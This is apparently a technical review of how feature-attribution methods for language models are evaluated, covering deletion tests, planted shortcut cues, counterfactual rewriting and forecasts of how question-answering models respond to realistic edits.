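Most experiments on trained models are deletion tests or planted-cue tests. In a deletion test, researchers remove the words that an attribution ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. In a planted-cue test, they train a model to rely on a word they choose and check whether the attribution highlights it. Deletion tests remain standard, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* uses several to compare methods on six models. Researchers did not design either kind of test to check whether an attribution predicts the effect of a plausible edit, though some recent versions come closer to doing so.

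### A deletion test step by step

The tester ranks the tokens of a text by score, removes a fixed share from the top, runs the model on what is left and records the drop in the probability of its original answer. The name for this drop is comprehensiveness, and a large one counts in the attribution's favour. For sufficiency, the tester keeps only the top tokens and removes the rest, so a small drop is better. With $F$ for the probability of the original answer and $\tilde{x}$ for the altered text, both measures are

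$$F(x) - F(\tilde{x})$$

The ERASER benchmark made sufficiency and comprehensiveness standard metrics in 2020. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) average sufficiency over texts that keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, and comprehensiveness over texts with those same percentages removed.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The attribution ranks "gorgeous" and "seductive" highest. The third row of the table adds a hypothetical figure to complete the example.

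| Text the model reads | Probability of "positive" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| The whole review | 0.78 | |
| "gorgeous seductive" | 0.72 | 0.06 (sufficiency) |
| "a witty movie" | 0.60 | 0.18 (comprehensiveness) |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the difference between the whole review and an empty one. Other pairs of words might preserve as much, so Basu and Chakraborty repeat the test with 50 random sets of the same size. If the highlighted words preserve more than 46 of those sets do, their win rate is 92%.

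Basu and Chakraborty also applied both raw comprehensiveness and the win rate against random sets to 120 tests that removed steps from a model's written reasoning instead of tokens from its input. The two scores led to different verdicts in 44% of the tests. In nearly all of these, the raw score was favourable and the win rate was not, because removing random steps did similar damage.

A deletion test measures how the model responds when words are missing. The figures above don't indicate how the model would rate "a dull, witty, seductive movie".

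### The out-of-distribution objection

People don't write reviews that consist only of "gorgeous seductive". Hooker and colleagues objected in 2019 that the strangeness of such inputs may be what lowers performance. Hase and colleagues think this objection needs a stronger basis. For a single trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the output to change. Training a model to read such text might change its response, but would also produce a different model from the one being tested.

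Hase and colleagues argue that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its training data. But when an input is unlike anything in that data, the model's response also depends on its random starting weights and training settings, which people don't intend to ask about. Hase and colleagues call explanations that rely on such inputs "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

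They illustrate this with BERT, an early transformer. Suppose someone trains it to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. Each explanation then compares the word's output with that of a lone mask token, which never occurred in the sentiment data. If two training runs both output 0.95 for "gorgeous", but one outputs 0.5 for the mask and the other 0.9, the word scores 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, even though both models learned the same thing about it. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) similarly argues that an attribution's bias toward certain words or positions can depend on the random seed.

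Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove a token:

- cut it out, which shortens the text
- put a mask token in its place
- set its embedding to zero
- leave the text alone but block the model's attention to the token
- average the predictions over words that a language model proposes for the gap

The researchers trained ten copies each of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on two datasets, and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. All five removal methods were applied to the same tokens, so the researchers took a larger loss of accuracy as a sign of a stranger input. Mask tokens and blocked attention reduced accuracy the least. On film-review sentences, BERT lost up to 10.45 points more accuracy with zero embeddings than with mask tokens. Filling the gaps with proposed words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

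That last result is hard to interpret for realistic changes. A language model might well fill the gap in "a ___ movie" with "dull". The new text is ordinary and a good classifier should change its answer, but the experiment counts the change as an error because it compares the answer with the original label. Accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the classifier responded to a replacement's strangeness or to its meaning.

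### Training models on text with gaps

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose also training the model on inputs with missing tokens. Each example appears twice in its batch under the same label, once in full and once with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Accuracy on text with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of removal method almost stopped mattering.

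The training also changed the test scores. As one baseline, Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of tokens for each text and kept the set that scored best. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, this baseline's comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points after the training. They conclude that strange inputs make the measures easier to optimise, because more easily found tokens push the model's confidence to an extreme when removed.

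This random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, although LIME did better than the gradient methods. Only a search that improved its candidate sets step by step beat random search consistently. Such searches directly optimise the model's response to deletion, so their success is not evidence that they would predict its response when words are replaced. The training also prepares the model only for missing words, not for replaced ones.

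In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) addressed a flaw in an earlier method, ROAR, which retrained the model on inputs with the highlighted parts removed. The pattern of gaps could itself reveal the right class. They instead fine-tuned a copy of the model on inputs with random gaps, and never removed a larger share of an input in testing than in fine-tuning. To check the procedure, they added increasing amounts of noise to an attribution method, so they knew the correct ranking of the resulting versions in advance. Their procedure recovered this ranking better than earlier measures did. Ordinary deletion scores sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

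The result still describes the fine-tuned copy. Basu and Chakraborty object that an auditor needs to know about the model that people actually use.

In August 2026 the company Guide Labs made familiarity with the altered inputs part of the definition of faithfulness. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions, and only under two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of each intervention within a tolerance $\xi$:

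$$\bigl|\Delta\ell - \widehat{\Delta\ell}\bigr| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta\ell$ is the measured change in the logit, the model's raw score for an output before it becomes a probability, and $\widehat{\Delta\ell}$ is the change that the attribution implies. The second condition, validity, requires that training included the altered inputs or explicitly prepared the model for them. Their own model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing texts with randomly masked tokens, so masks are a familiar sign of missing information. They argue that gradients fail the agreement condition, and that SHAP and occlusion fail the validity condition when they fill gaps with unfamiliar values.

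Anyone who uses this definition must state which changes an attribution covers. Scores that are faithful for masking one token may not be faithful for masking two, as with the zero scores that occlusion gives for the OR model of the two films. Replacing "documentary" with "romance" may meet the validity condition without special training, since ordinary text contains both words, but a masking score would still have to pass the agreement test for that replacement.

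### Deletion tests on current language models

Most current language models are trained to predict the next token and get no such practice with gaps. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models of this kind, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English datasets. They kept the 20% of tokens ranked highest by attention weights or gradients, and either deleted the others or replaced them with words from other examples, excluding words that strongly suggest a label. In the review above, this filler lowers the probability from 0.72 to 0.61 and the win rate from 92% to 68%.

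Using filler instead of deleting words sometimes reversed the result. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the attention scores of Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with filler. For Qwen 2.5, the win rates were nearly equal, at 77.3% and 77.5%. The result for attention scores reversed in 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method did worse than random words.

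Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both figures and trusting a verdict more when the two agree. That is sensible advice about removal, but the filler doesn't make the edit any more realistic. It turns the review into "gorgeous a seductive an", which contains only familiar words but is nonsense.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a different fault in a gentler deletion test, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. A method that gives higher scores on average therefore keeps more of the text. On long film reviews with Llama 3.1, random scores kept about 80 words and Integrated Gradients kept about 18. Random scores also did better on sufficiency, with 0.132 against 0.089 for Integrated Gradients (higher is better in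 this version).

Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. No method was then clearly best on sufficiency, and most beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the methods rank the top words badly or the models need more context. They also acknowledge that the altered embeddings may not resemble natural text. Zero embeddings are still common. For example, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses them to test attributions on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

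### Replacing words with fluent text

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replaced deletion with rewriting. They used a second language model as an editor. To train it, they masked 5% to 50% of the tokens in each example, added the example's label and had the editor reproduce the original text. The test of an attribution method then has four steps:

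1. Run the model under study and note its answer and the runner-up label.
2. Score each token by how much it favours the answer over the runner-up, which is a contrastive attribution.
3. Mask the top 10% of tokens and have the editor fill the gaps to suit the runner-up label.
4. Run the model on the new text. If the answer is the same, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

An attribution method does better when the editor has to change fewer tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh applied the test to two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for each dataset and one that only follows general instructions. The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked over 200 examples, using the smallest of three editors. Examples whose answer never changed count as 50%.

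| Method | Review sentences, fine-tuned | Review sentences, general | Long reviews, general | News topics, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 33.5 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Occlusion | 35.5 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Random | 44.6 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

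For the fine-tuned model, gradient norms and occlusion were clearly better than random choice on review sentences. For the general model, their advantage shrank to a few points, and on news topics no method consistently beat random choice. Integrated Gradients may have done poorly partly because of its settings. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps from the baseline to the input, while Sundararajan and colleagues recommend at least 20.

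With the fine-tuned model, fluent replacement by the three editors and the four kinds of removal produced similar rankings of the methods. With the general model, the editors still agreed with each other, but the removal rankings differed from theirs and from one another.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute the difference to strange inputs. They counted a text as out of distribution if the model gave it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. For the general model, this applied to 93% to 99% of texts with mask tokens, 20% to 81% of texts with deletions and 1% to 11% of texts from the editors. Mask tokens were among the worst fillers here, although they had been among the best for BERT, whose pretraining includes them. For the fine-tuned model, the rate was below 3% with every method. This low rate doesn't mean that a row of mask tokens is natural text, because fine-tuning can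 make a model less sensitive to unusual style, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note.

This test comes closer to realistic edits than the others described so far. It can show whether an attribution identifies places where a fluent change would alter the answer, but not whether a particular change would, because the editor chooses words to get a different answer. The editor may also change many words at once, or exploit a quirk of the model that has little to do with the meaning of the text. Hand-edited question sets avoid some of these problems by fixing the change in advance.

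### Planting a cue

All these tests lack an independent record of what the model relied on. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created one by planting a shortcut, a superficial cue that gives away the label. They invented tokens such as "#0" and "#1", inserted them at random positions in copies of real texts and set the labels according to one of three rules:

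- A single token determines the label.
- The token determines the label only if a particular second token is also present.
- The order of two tokens determines the label.

The new examples enlarged each dataset by 20%. For the rules with two tokens, Bastings and colleagues also put one of the tokens into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that a model could not infer the label from that token alone.

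The researchers then checked that the models had learned the rule. On test texts that all contained the cue, models trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average. An attribution that ranks other words above the cue is therefore wrong about what matters most to the model.

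Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top in film-review sentences. A method that finds one token of every planted pair scores 0.50.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, order | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
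| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

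No method was best in every test, and small choices in how a method was applied greatly changed the results. A token's gradient is a vector with one entry for each dimension of the token's embedding. Scoring tokens by the magnitude of this vector found almost every cue in BERT, while scoring them by the mean of its entries missed more than half. Hase and colleagues had found plain gradients much worse than other methods, but they summed the entries, which ranks tokens exactly as the mean does. That choice may explain much of the disagreement between the two papers.

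Even when a method scores perfectly on the order rule, a reader may not be able to predict the model's answer from its highlights. They correctly mark "#0" and "#1" but don't show that swapping the two would reverse the answer. The planted rules are also unusually simple, since an artificial token decides the label regardless of the rest of the text. A method that misses such a cue is unreliable for that model, but one that finds it may still fail when a model combines many weak pieces of evidence.

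Researchers have since planted hints in prompts to test models' self-explanations as well. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, still tested token attributions, but with a more natural cue. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The planted names occurred in about 0.3% of the training reviews.

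Swapping one actor's name for another could occur in real text. When Eshuijs and colleagues put the "negative" actor into positive reviews, accuracy fell from 84% to 54%. Putting the "positive" actor into negative reviews reduced accuracy from 70% to 33%. They then compared the attribution scores of planted names with those of random names in the same reviews. LIME and a new method both separated the two groups better than Integrated Gradients did. The new method finds the attention heads that contribute most towards one label and traces their effect back to individual tokens.

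The experiment confirms that some attributions can reveal reliance on a plausible cue. It did not test whether a high score for a name in a particular review predicts that changing the name will change the model's answer. The model still classified 54% of positive reviews correctly when they contained the "negative" actor's name, so the name often didn't decide the answer.

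## Hand-built realistic edits in reading comprehension

Eshuijs and colleagues did not use their scores to predict how the model would respond to a different name. Ye and colleagues had made such predictions in 2021, using realistic edits and models that answer questions about a text.

The models tested were versions of RoBERTa fine-tuned for reading comprehension. They are far smaller and weaker than current language models, and they select an answer instead of composing one. The results therefore measure how attributions performed on an older kind of model, though anyone could apply the same procedure to a newer one.

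### From a hypothesis to a forecast

The procedure has four steps:

1. State a hypothesis about how the model reaches its answer, such as "the model compares the genres of the two films".
2. Take a question and its text, $D_0$, and make a few realistic edits, $D_1, \dots, D_k$.
3. Run the model on all of them and record a label $z$, which is 1 if the answers fit the hypothesis and 0 if they do not.
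4. Predict $z$ from an attribution of $D_0$ alone.

For the last step, Ye and colleagues decided which tokens ought to matter under the hypothesis and reduced the scores of those tokens to one number, $f$. With $P$ for the chosen tokens, $s_i$ for the score of a token and $s_{ij}$ for the score of a pair, the basic rule is

$$f = \sum_{i \in P} s_i \quad \text{(single tokens)}, \qquad f = \sum_{i \in P \,\text{or}\, j \in P} s_{ij} \quad \text{(pairs)}$$

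The forecast is $z = 1$ if $f$ is above a threshold. Simulation accuracy is the share of correct forecasts at the threshold that works best for the method. The second measure, AUC, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with $z=1$ has a higher $f$ than a randomly chosen case with $z=0$, so 50% is chance.

This test applies a fixed rule to the attribution scores instead of having a person read a heat map. That rules out the misreadings that Schuff and colleagues found, such as underrating short words, but it also means that a method can fail because the rule is poorly suited to its scores. Ye and colleagues raise this possibility for DiffMask, a method that learns which tokens it can mask without changing the model's answer. DiffMask gave high scores to many tokens at once, and a different rule might have worked better with those scores.

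### Questions that compare two things

Two of the three sets of questions come from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that usually require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The RoBERTa model for this dataset reached an F1 score of 77.2. F1 measures how much the words in the model's answers overlap with those in the correct answers.

Most yes/no questions in HotpotQA ask either "Are A and B both ...?" or "Are A and B of the same ...?". To test the hypothesis that the model compares the property in question, Ye and colleagues marked the words that state this property for A and for B. They then gave each one of two values, in every combination, which made four texts including the original. One question was "Were Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts both from Germany?" The text called Walter a German physicist and Eyharts a general in the French Air Force, so the two values were "German" and "French".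 The last two columns of the table show how two hypothetical models would answer.

| Eyharts | Walter | Correct answer | Model that ignores both words | Model that reads only about Eyharts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | German (original) | no | no | no |
| German | German | yes | no | yes |
| French | French | no | no | no |
| German | French | no | no | yes |

The label $z$ is 1 if at least one edit changes the model's answer. The model that ignores both words correctly gets a 0, but the model that uses only the information about Eyharts gets a 1 even though it compares nothing. The label therefore records whether the property words matter at all, which is a weaker claim than the hypothesis. Ye and colleagues chose a binary label because the real model's behaviour was close to all-or-nothing, with the property words mattering in some sets but not in others.

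They looked through 61 questions to find 50 to annotate, skipping those whose text never names the property being asked about, such as one that asked whether two places in China were coastal cities. The test therefore covers only questions for which a person can point to the words that should matter. Each of the 50 questions has a set of texts, 200 in total, and the model's answer changed in 52% of the sets.

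### Questions with a misleading sentence added

A "bridge" question in HotpotQA has two steps. One example asks "What government position is held by the woman" and identifies her only through a further clause. The model answered "United States Ambassador". In the best pairwise attribution, the strongest connection ran between "what government position" and that answer, which suggested that the model had disregarded the clause. When Ye and colleagues added a sentence saying that Hillary Clinton had served as secretary of state, the model switched to "United States secretary".

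The hypothesis for bridge questions was that the model uses the whole question and takes no such shortcut. Two of the researchers each wrote one misleading sentence for each of 50 questions, giving 150 texts. Each sentence answers the main part of the question but leaves the correct answer to the full question unchanged. Here $z$ is 1 if the model keeps its answer both times. It changed its answer in 56% of the sets. The number used for the forecast was the share of the question's importance that falls on its main part,

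$$f = \frac{\text{importance of the main part}}{\text{importance of the whole question}}$$

so a high value predicts that the model will be misled.

The third set uses SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. In 2017, Jia and Liang wrote sentences that closely resemble a SQuAD question but contain a wrong answer, and crowdworkers paraphrased and checked them. Adding such a sentence to the end of the passage lowered the F1 score of Ye and colleagues' model from 92.2 to 68.0. Ye and colleagues kept the questions with more than three valid misleading sentences, which left 276 sets and 1,506 texts. They hypothesized that none of these sentences would mislead the model.

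The forecast relied on the importance of the proper nouns and numbers in the question. In "What Florida stadium was considered for Super Bowl 50", these are "Florida", "Super Bowl" and "50". A model that uses all of them should not take its answer from a sentence about some other stadium or event.

In both of these settings, the edit leaves every scored word in place. A high score for "Florida" is taken as a sign that the model checks which state the stadium is in, not as a prediction of what happens if "Florida" changes. Only the yes/no questions test whether changing a highlighted word changes the answer, which is how heat maps are usually read.

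### Attention attribution, one layer at a time

The best forecasts came from a method that scores pairs of tokens through the model's attention. In each attention head of a transformer, every token receives information from the other tokens, and a weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much token $i$ receives from token $j$. The weights alone are unreliable as scores for pairs, because a large weight can carry information that has no effect on the answer. *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from BERT in which the marker between two sentences received large weights but contributed little to the prediction.

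Hao and colleagues therefore applied the idea of Integrated Gradients to the weights. They scale the weights up from zero to their real values and accumulate the gradient of the output on the way. As Ye and colleagues describe the method, it treats all layers together:

$$\text{Attr}(A) = A \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(D, \alpha A)}{\partial A}\,d\alpha$$

Here $A$ contains the attention weights of every layer, $F(D, \alpha A)$ is the model's output on $D$ with all those weights multiplied by $\alpha$, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The score $s_{ij}$ of a pair is the sum of its entries over all heads and layers.

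A transformer computes the attention weights of a higher layer from the outputs of the lower layers, so the weights in different layers are not independent. Setting all the weights by hand breaks this connection, and the gradient for a lower layer then leaves out any effect that the layer has by changing attention in higher layers.

A network with two links shows the error. Suppose the first layer's link has weight $a = 1$, the second layer copies this value as its own weight $b$, and the output equals $b$. Cutting the first link would reduce the output from 1 to 0. But if both weights are scaled together by $\alpha$, the output is $\alpha b$, which does not contain $a$, so the first link gets a score of 0 and the second gets all the attribution.

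Ye and colleagues changed the procedure to scale one layer at a time and let the model compute the other layers as usual:

$$\text{Attr}(A_i) = A_i \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_{/i}(D, \alpha A_i)}{\partial A_i}\,d\alpha$$

The subscript $/i$ means that only layer $i$ is altered. In the small network, scaling $a$ now also changes $b$, so the first link scores 1. The second link also scores 1, so the total is 2 even though the output is 1. Within each layer, the scores sum to the difference between the real output and the output with that layer's attention set to zero, but their sum over all layers has no such meaning. This does little harm to a forecast based on a threshold.

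It is unclear how new the change is. Hao and colleagues explain their formula for the heads of a single layer and describe its starting point as a state in which no token attends to any other "in a layer". Taken literally, this description is close to the version that Ye and colleagues present as their improvement. The experiments by Ye and colleagues still compare two different procedures, regardless of which one was the original method.

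Both procedures leave the text intact, which avoids nonsense such as a question with half its words masked, but they still put the model in unfamiliar internal states. A token's attention weights normally sum to 1, and halfway through the integral they sum to 0.5, which no text would produce.

Hao and colleagues used their attribution scores to change a model's behaviour. They collected high-scoring word patterns from 3,000 examples and inserted the strongest into other texts. In one task, BERT judges whether a second sentence follows from a first. Inserting "with" and "math" into the second sentence reduced accuracy from 82.87% to 0.8% on examples where it does follow. Scores from one text thus exposed a weakness that affected many others. The inserted words made no sense in their new places, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well the scores predict the effect of a sensible edit.

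### How well the forecasts worked

All figures in the table are percentages. The majority guess always predicts the more common label, and the model's confidence is the probability it gave to its original answer.

| Method | Yes/no, accuracy | Yes/no, AUC | Bridge, accuracy | Bridge, AUC | SQuAD, accuracy | SQuAD, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 52.0 | | 56.0 | | 52.1 | |
| Model's confidence | 64.0 | 49.8 | 66.0 | 65.9 | 58.3 | 57.8 |
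| LIME | 72.0 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 71.4 | 67.7 | 68.3 |
| SHAP | 72.0 | 70.5 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.0 | 75.2 | 72.0 | 77.9 | 61.6 | 61.1 |
| DiffMask | 66.0 | 60.2 | 68.0 | 62.3 | 57.6 | 53.6 |
| Archipelago (pairs) | 56.0 | 53.2 | 62.0 | 57.5 | 58.6 | 56.2 |
| Attention attribution (pairs) | 66.0 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 79.1 | 69.4 | 72.5 |
| Layer-wise version (pairs) | 84.0 | 87.9 | 78.0 | 81.7 | 70.0 | 72.1 |

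On yes/no questions, the token methods LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients each predicted 72% of the labels correctly, compared with 52% for always guessing the majority label. Their AUC values, which don't depend on choosing a good threshold, were also well above chance.

The layer-wise version did clearly better on yes/no questions, as the film example illustrates. It attributed the answer "yes" mainly to the question and only slightly to "documentary", which fits a model that kept answering "yes" whatever the genres were. To a person, this attribution looks less sensible than one that highlights both genres.

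On questions with a misleading sentence, the layer-wise version's advantage nearly disappeared. SHAP came within two points of it on bridge questions, and LIME came within 2.3 points on SQuAD. The original attention attribution had a slightly higher AUC than the layer-wise version on SQuAD. One possible reason is that these forecasts depend on whether the model uses certain words in the question, which a score for each word can show fairly well.

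### Why Archipelago did poorly

Archipelago also scores combinations of tokens, but it did worse than LIME and SHAP in every setting and barely better than chance on yes/no questions. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, define the score of a set of features $I$ as

$$\phi(I) = f(x^*_I + x'_{\setminus I}) - f(x')$$

where $x^*$ is the real input and $x'$ the baseline. The method keeps the tokens in $I$, replaces everything else with blanks, and compares the output with that for an entirely blank text.

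Tsang and colleagues illustrate this with the phrase "not very bad". They blank out "not" to score "very bad" by itself, because those two words should count as negative when nothing reverses them. The method assumes that blanks do not interact with the remaining words. That is plausible for sentiment, since "very bad" means something without the rest of the review, but much less plausible for question answering. Scoring the two occurrences of "documentary" as a set would mean blanking out the question, and the model would have to answer "yes" or "no" without it. Ye and colleagues note that the method can produce nonsensical inputs on a task this complex, but they do not test whether this caused the poor results.

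Even with perfectly meaningful blanks, the formula would not reveal how two words combine. In the AND model of the two films, the output is 1 with both words and 0 with neither, so the pair scores 1. In the OR model the outputs are the same and the pair again scores 1. Archipelago has a separate step for detecting interactions, which measures by how much the joint effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects:

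$$\bigl[f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither})\bigr]^2$$

The quantity in brackets is 1 for AND and −1 for OR, which would tell them apart, but squaring it makes both 1.

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested Archipelago on small networks trained to perfect accuracy on artificial languages, where the right answer was known. In one language, a string is valid only if its first two symbols are identical, so an interaction method should rank that pair above all others. A method that always does so scores 1, and random rankings would score about 0.5. Archipelago scored 0.30 with an all-zero baseline and 0.24 with baselines taken from valid strings, but 1.00 with baselines taken from invalid ones. On a language of nested brackets, it scored between 0.25 and 0.55 with four baselines.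 A method that removes both symbols and measures the change scored 1.00 there with its best baseline.

Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago consistently fails to find the right interactions. However, they also report a perfect score for it with invalid strings, which suggests that the method depends heavily on the baseline. Scoring pairs therefore doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, even on strings of at most 20 symbols.

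### How much weight the numbers can bear

On yes/no questions, the layer-wise version made 42 correct forecasts out of 50 (84%), and the token methods made 36 (72%). With so few questions, the 95% intervals are wide, about 71% to 92% for the layer-wise version and about 58% to 83% for the token methods. Because every method was scored on the same questions, a direct comparison is more precise than these overlapping intervals suggest, and Ye and colleagues found the layer-wise version's advantage statistically significant.

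On bridge questions, the gap between 78% and 76% is a single forecast, 39 against 38. The layer-wise version was not significantly better there than SHAP, Integrated Gradients or the original attention attribution. On SQuAD, its lead over LIME is about six sets out of 276. Ye and colleagues mark that lead as significant, but it is unclear whether the mark refers to accuracy or AUC, because they describe their tests as comparisons of accuracy but print the marks beside the AUC values.

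The accuracies, including the layer-wise version's 84%, are also too high as estimates of how the methods would do on new questions, because the researchers picked each method's threshold to give the best result on the same questions they were scoring. With only 50 questions, this can raise accuracy substantially. On yes/no questions, the model's confidence had an AUC of 49.8%, no better than chance, but the best threshold gave it an accuracy of 64%. That is 12 points above the majority guess, as large as the layer-wise version's lead over the token methods. The researchers chose every method's threshold this way, so the choice does not explain away that lead. The lead is also supported by the AUC values, which were 87.9% for the layer-wise version and 75.2% for Integrated Gradients.

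Ye and colleagues suggest that token methods did worse on yes/no questions because reading comprehension depends on interactions between tokens, but their results do not isolate that cause. The rule for pairwise methods adds up every link that has a property word at either end. Totaling each token's links and then adding the totals for the property words would give almost the same number, differing only because links between property words would count twice. The forecast therefore does not depend on which word was paired with which. Two of the three pairwise methods did worse than LIME on yes/no questions, so the source of the scores seems to have mattered more than their format. A rule that used only the links between the two property words would have tested the idea more directly, since a model that compares two genres has to combine information about them at some point.

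Some of the edits are also less realistic than described. Ye and colleagues concede that the romance about smoking is implausible. A sentence added to the bridge questions describes an arena with a capacity of 221,000 and 10,000 seats. Another edit changes Ulrich Walter from a German to a French physicist but leaves him an astronaut of the DFVLR, the West German aerospace agency. A model that still treats him as German might be using that clue sensibly, but the test would count it as ignoring his nationality.

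A similar question applies to the added sentences, which Ye and colleagues call realistic because a search component could have retrieved them. In their system, a separate model first picks the two paragraphs for RoBERTa to read. According to the instructions in their code repository, *EvalQAExpl*, the selection comes from a stored file, so the selecting model could not have rejected a paragraph containing the misleading sentence. The test measures how RoBERTa responds to such a sentence, but not how often one would reach it.

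The forecasts are also narrow, predicting whether at least one edit in a set changes the answer but not which one. A user also has to suspect the right hypothesis and know which words' attributions to add up. The hypotheses here all concern what the text says. When Ye and colleagues reordered the paragraphs instead, the answer often changed in ways that no attribution could indicate.

Anyone who already has the edited texts does not need a forecast. The layer-wise version requires 240 gradient computations for one text, given the 20 steps that Hao and colleagues use and the 12 layers of the smaller RoBERTa model. Running the model on the three edited texts takes three runs and gives the label with certainty. Forecasting is useful for judging attributions. It might also be useful for warning of failures on edits that nobody has thought to write, but it would then have to work without a hypothesis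 supplied in advance.

### Follow-ups

Ye and Durrett (2021) remove part of the threshold problem in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* by replacing the hand-made rule with a learned one. They added up LIME or SHAP scores by part of speech, separately for the question and the passage, and trained a small classifier on 500 examples to predict whether a RoBERTa model's answer was correct. They tested the classifier on other examples and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

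On SQuAD passages with a misleading sentence, the classifier was right 70.3% of the time with LIME scores and 63.6% with the same information about the text but no attributions. When the model answered only the quarter of questions that the classifier rated most likely to be answered correctly, its F1 score was 92.3 with LIME and 82.9 without attributions. This is better evidence that token attributions contain something useful about a model's weaknesses, since the gain also appeared on unseen examples. But LIME added only one point of accuracy on ordinary HotpotQA questions and 0.8 on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The task was also easier than the one Ye and colleagues faced, because the classifier received an attribution of the misleading passage itself, while they had to predict the model's response from the original passage.

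In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) tested the layer-wise method. They compared scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer phrases, using BERT and BART, another early transformer, on two tasks that compare a statement with a piece of text. To measure simulatability, they trained a second model to reproduce the original model's predictions, with or without the highest-scoring parts marked in the input. Phrase pairs helped most in 9 of 12 comparisons, by up to 7.9 F1 points, and the best phrase pairs were consistently those built from layer-wise attention scores.

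In a deletion test by Sun and colleagues, removing the tokens in the layer-wise method's highest-scoring pairs mostly changed the prediction less often than removing random tokens did. Ye and colleagues found that the same method best predicted responses to replaced words, but they used different models and tasks, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Even so, anyone who had chosen a method by its deletion score would probably not have chosen this one.

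In the simulatability test of Sun and colleagues, the second model sees the same input as the first and never has to predict the effect of an edit, so this test is not a replication either. They left out larger language models because the scores take too much computation. The comparison reappears in a thesis from November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) is a closer successor. Its judge model reads an explanation of a question-answering model's original answer and predicts how that model will respond to a changed question or text. Nobody appears to have repeated the full 2021 test, with its hypotheses and hand-built sets, on a large language model.

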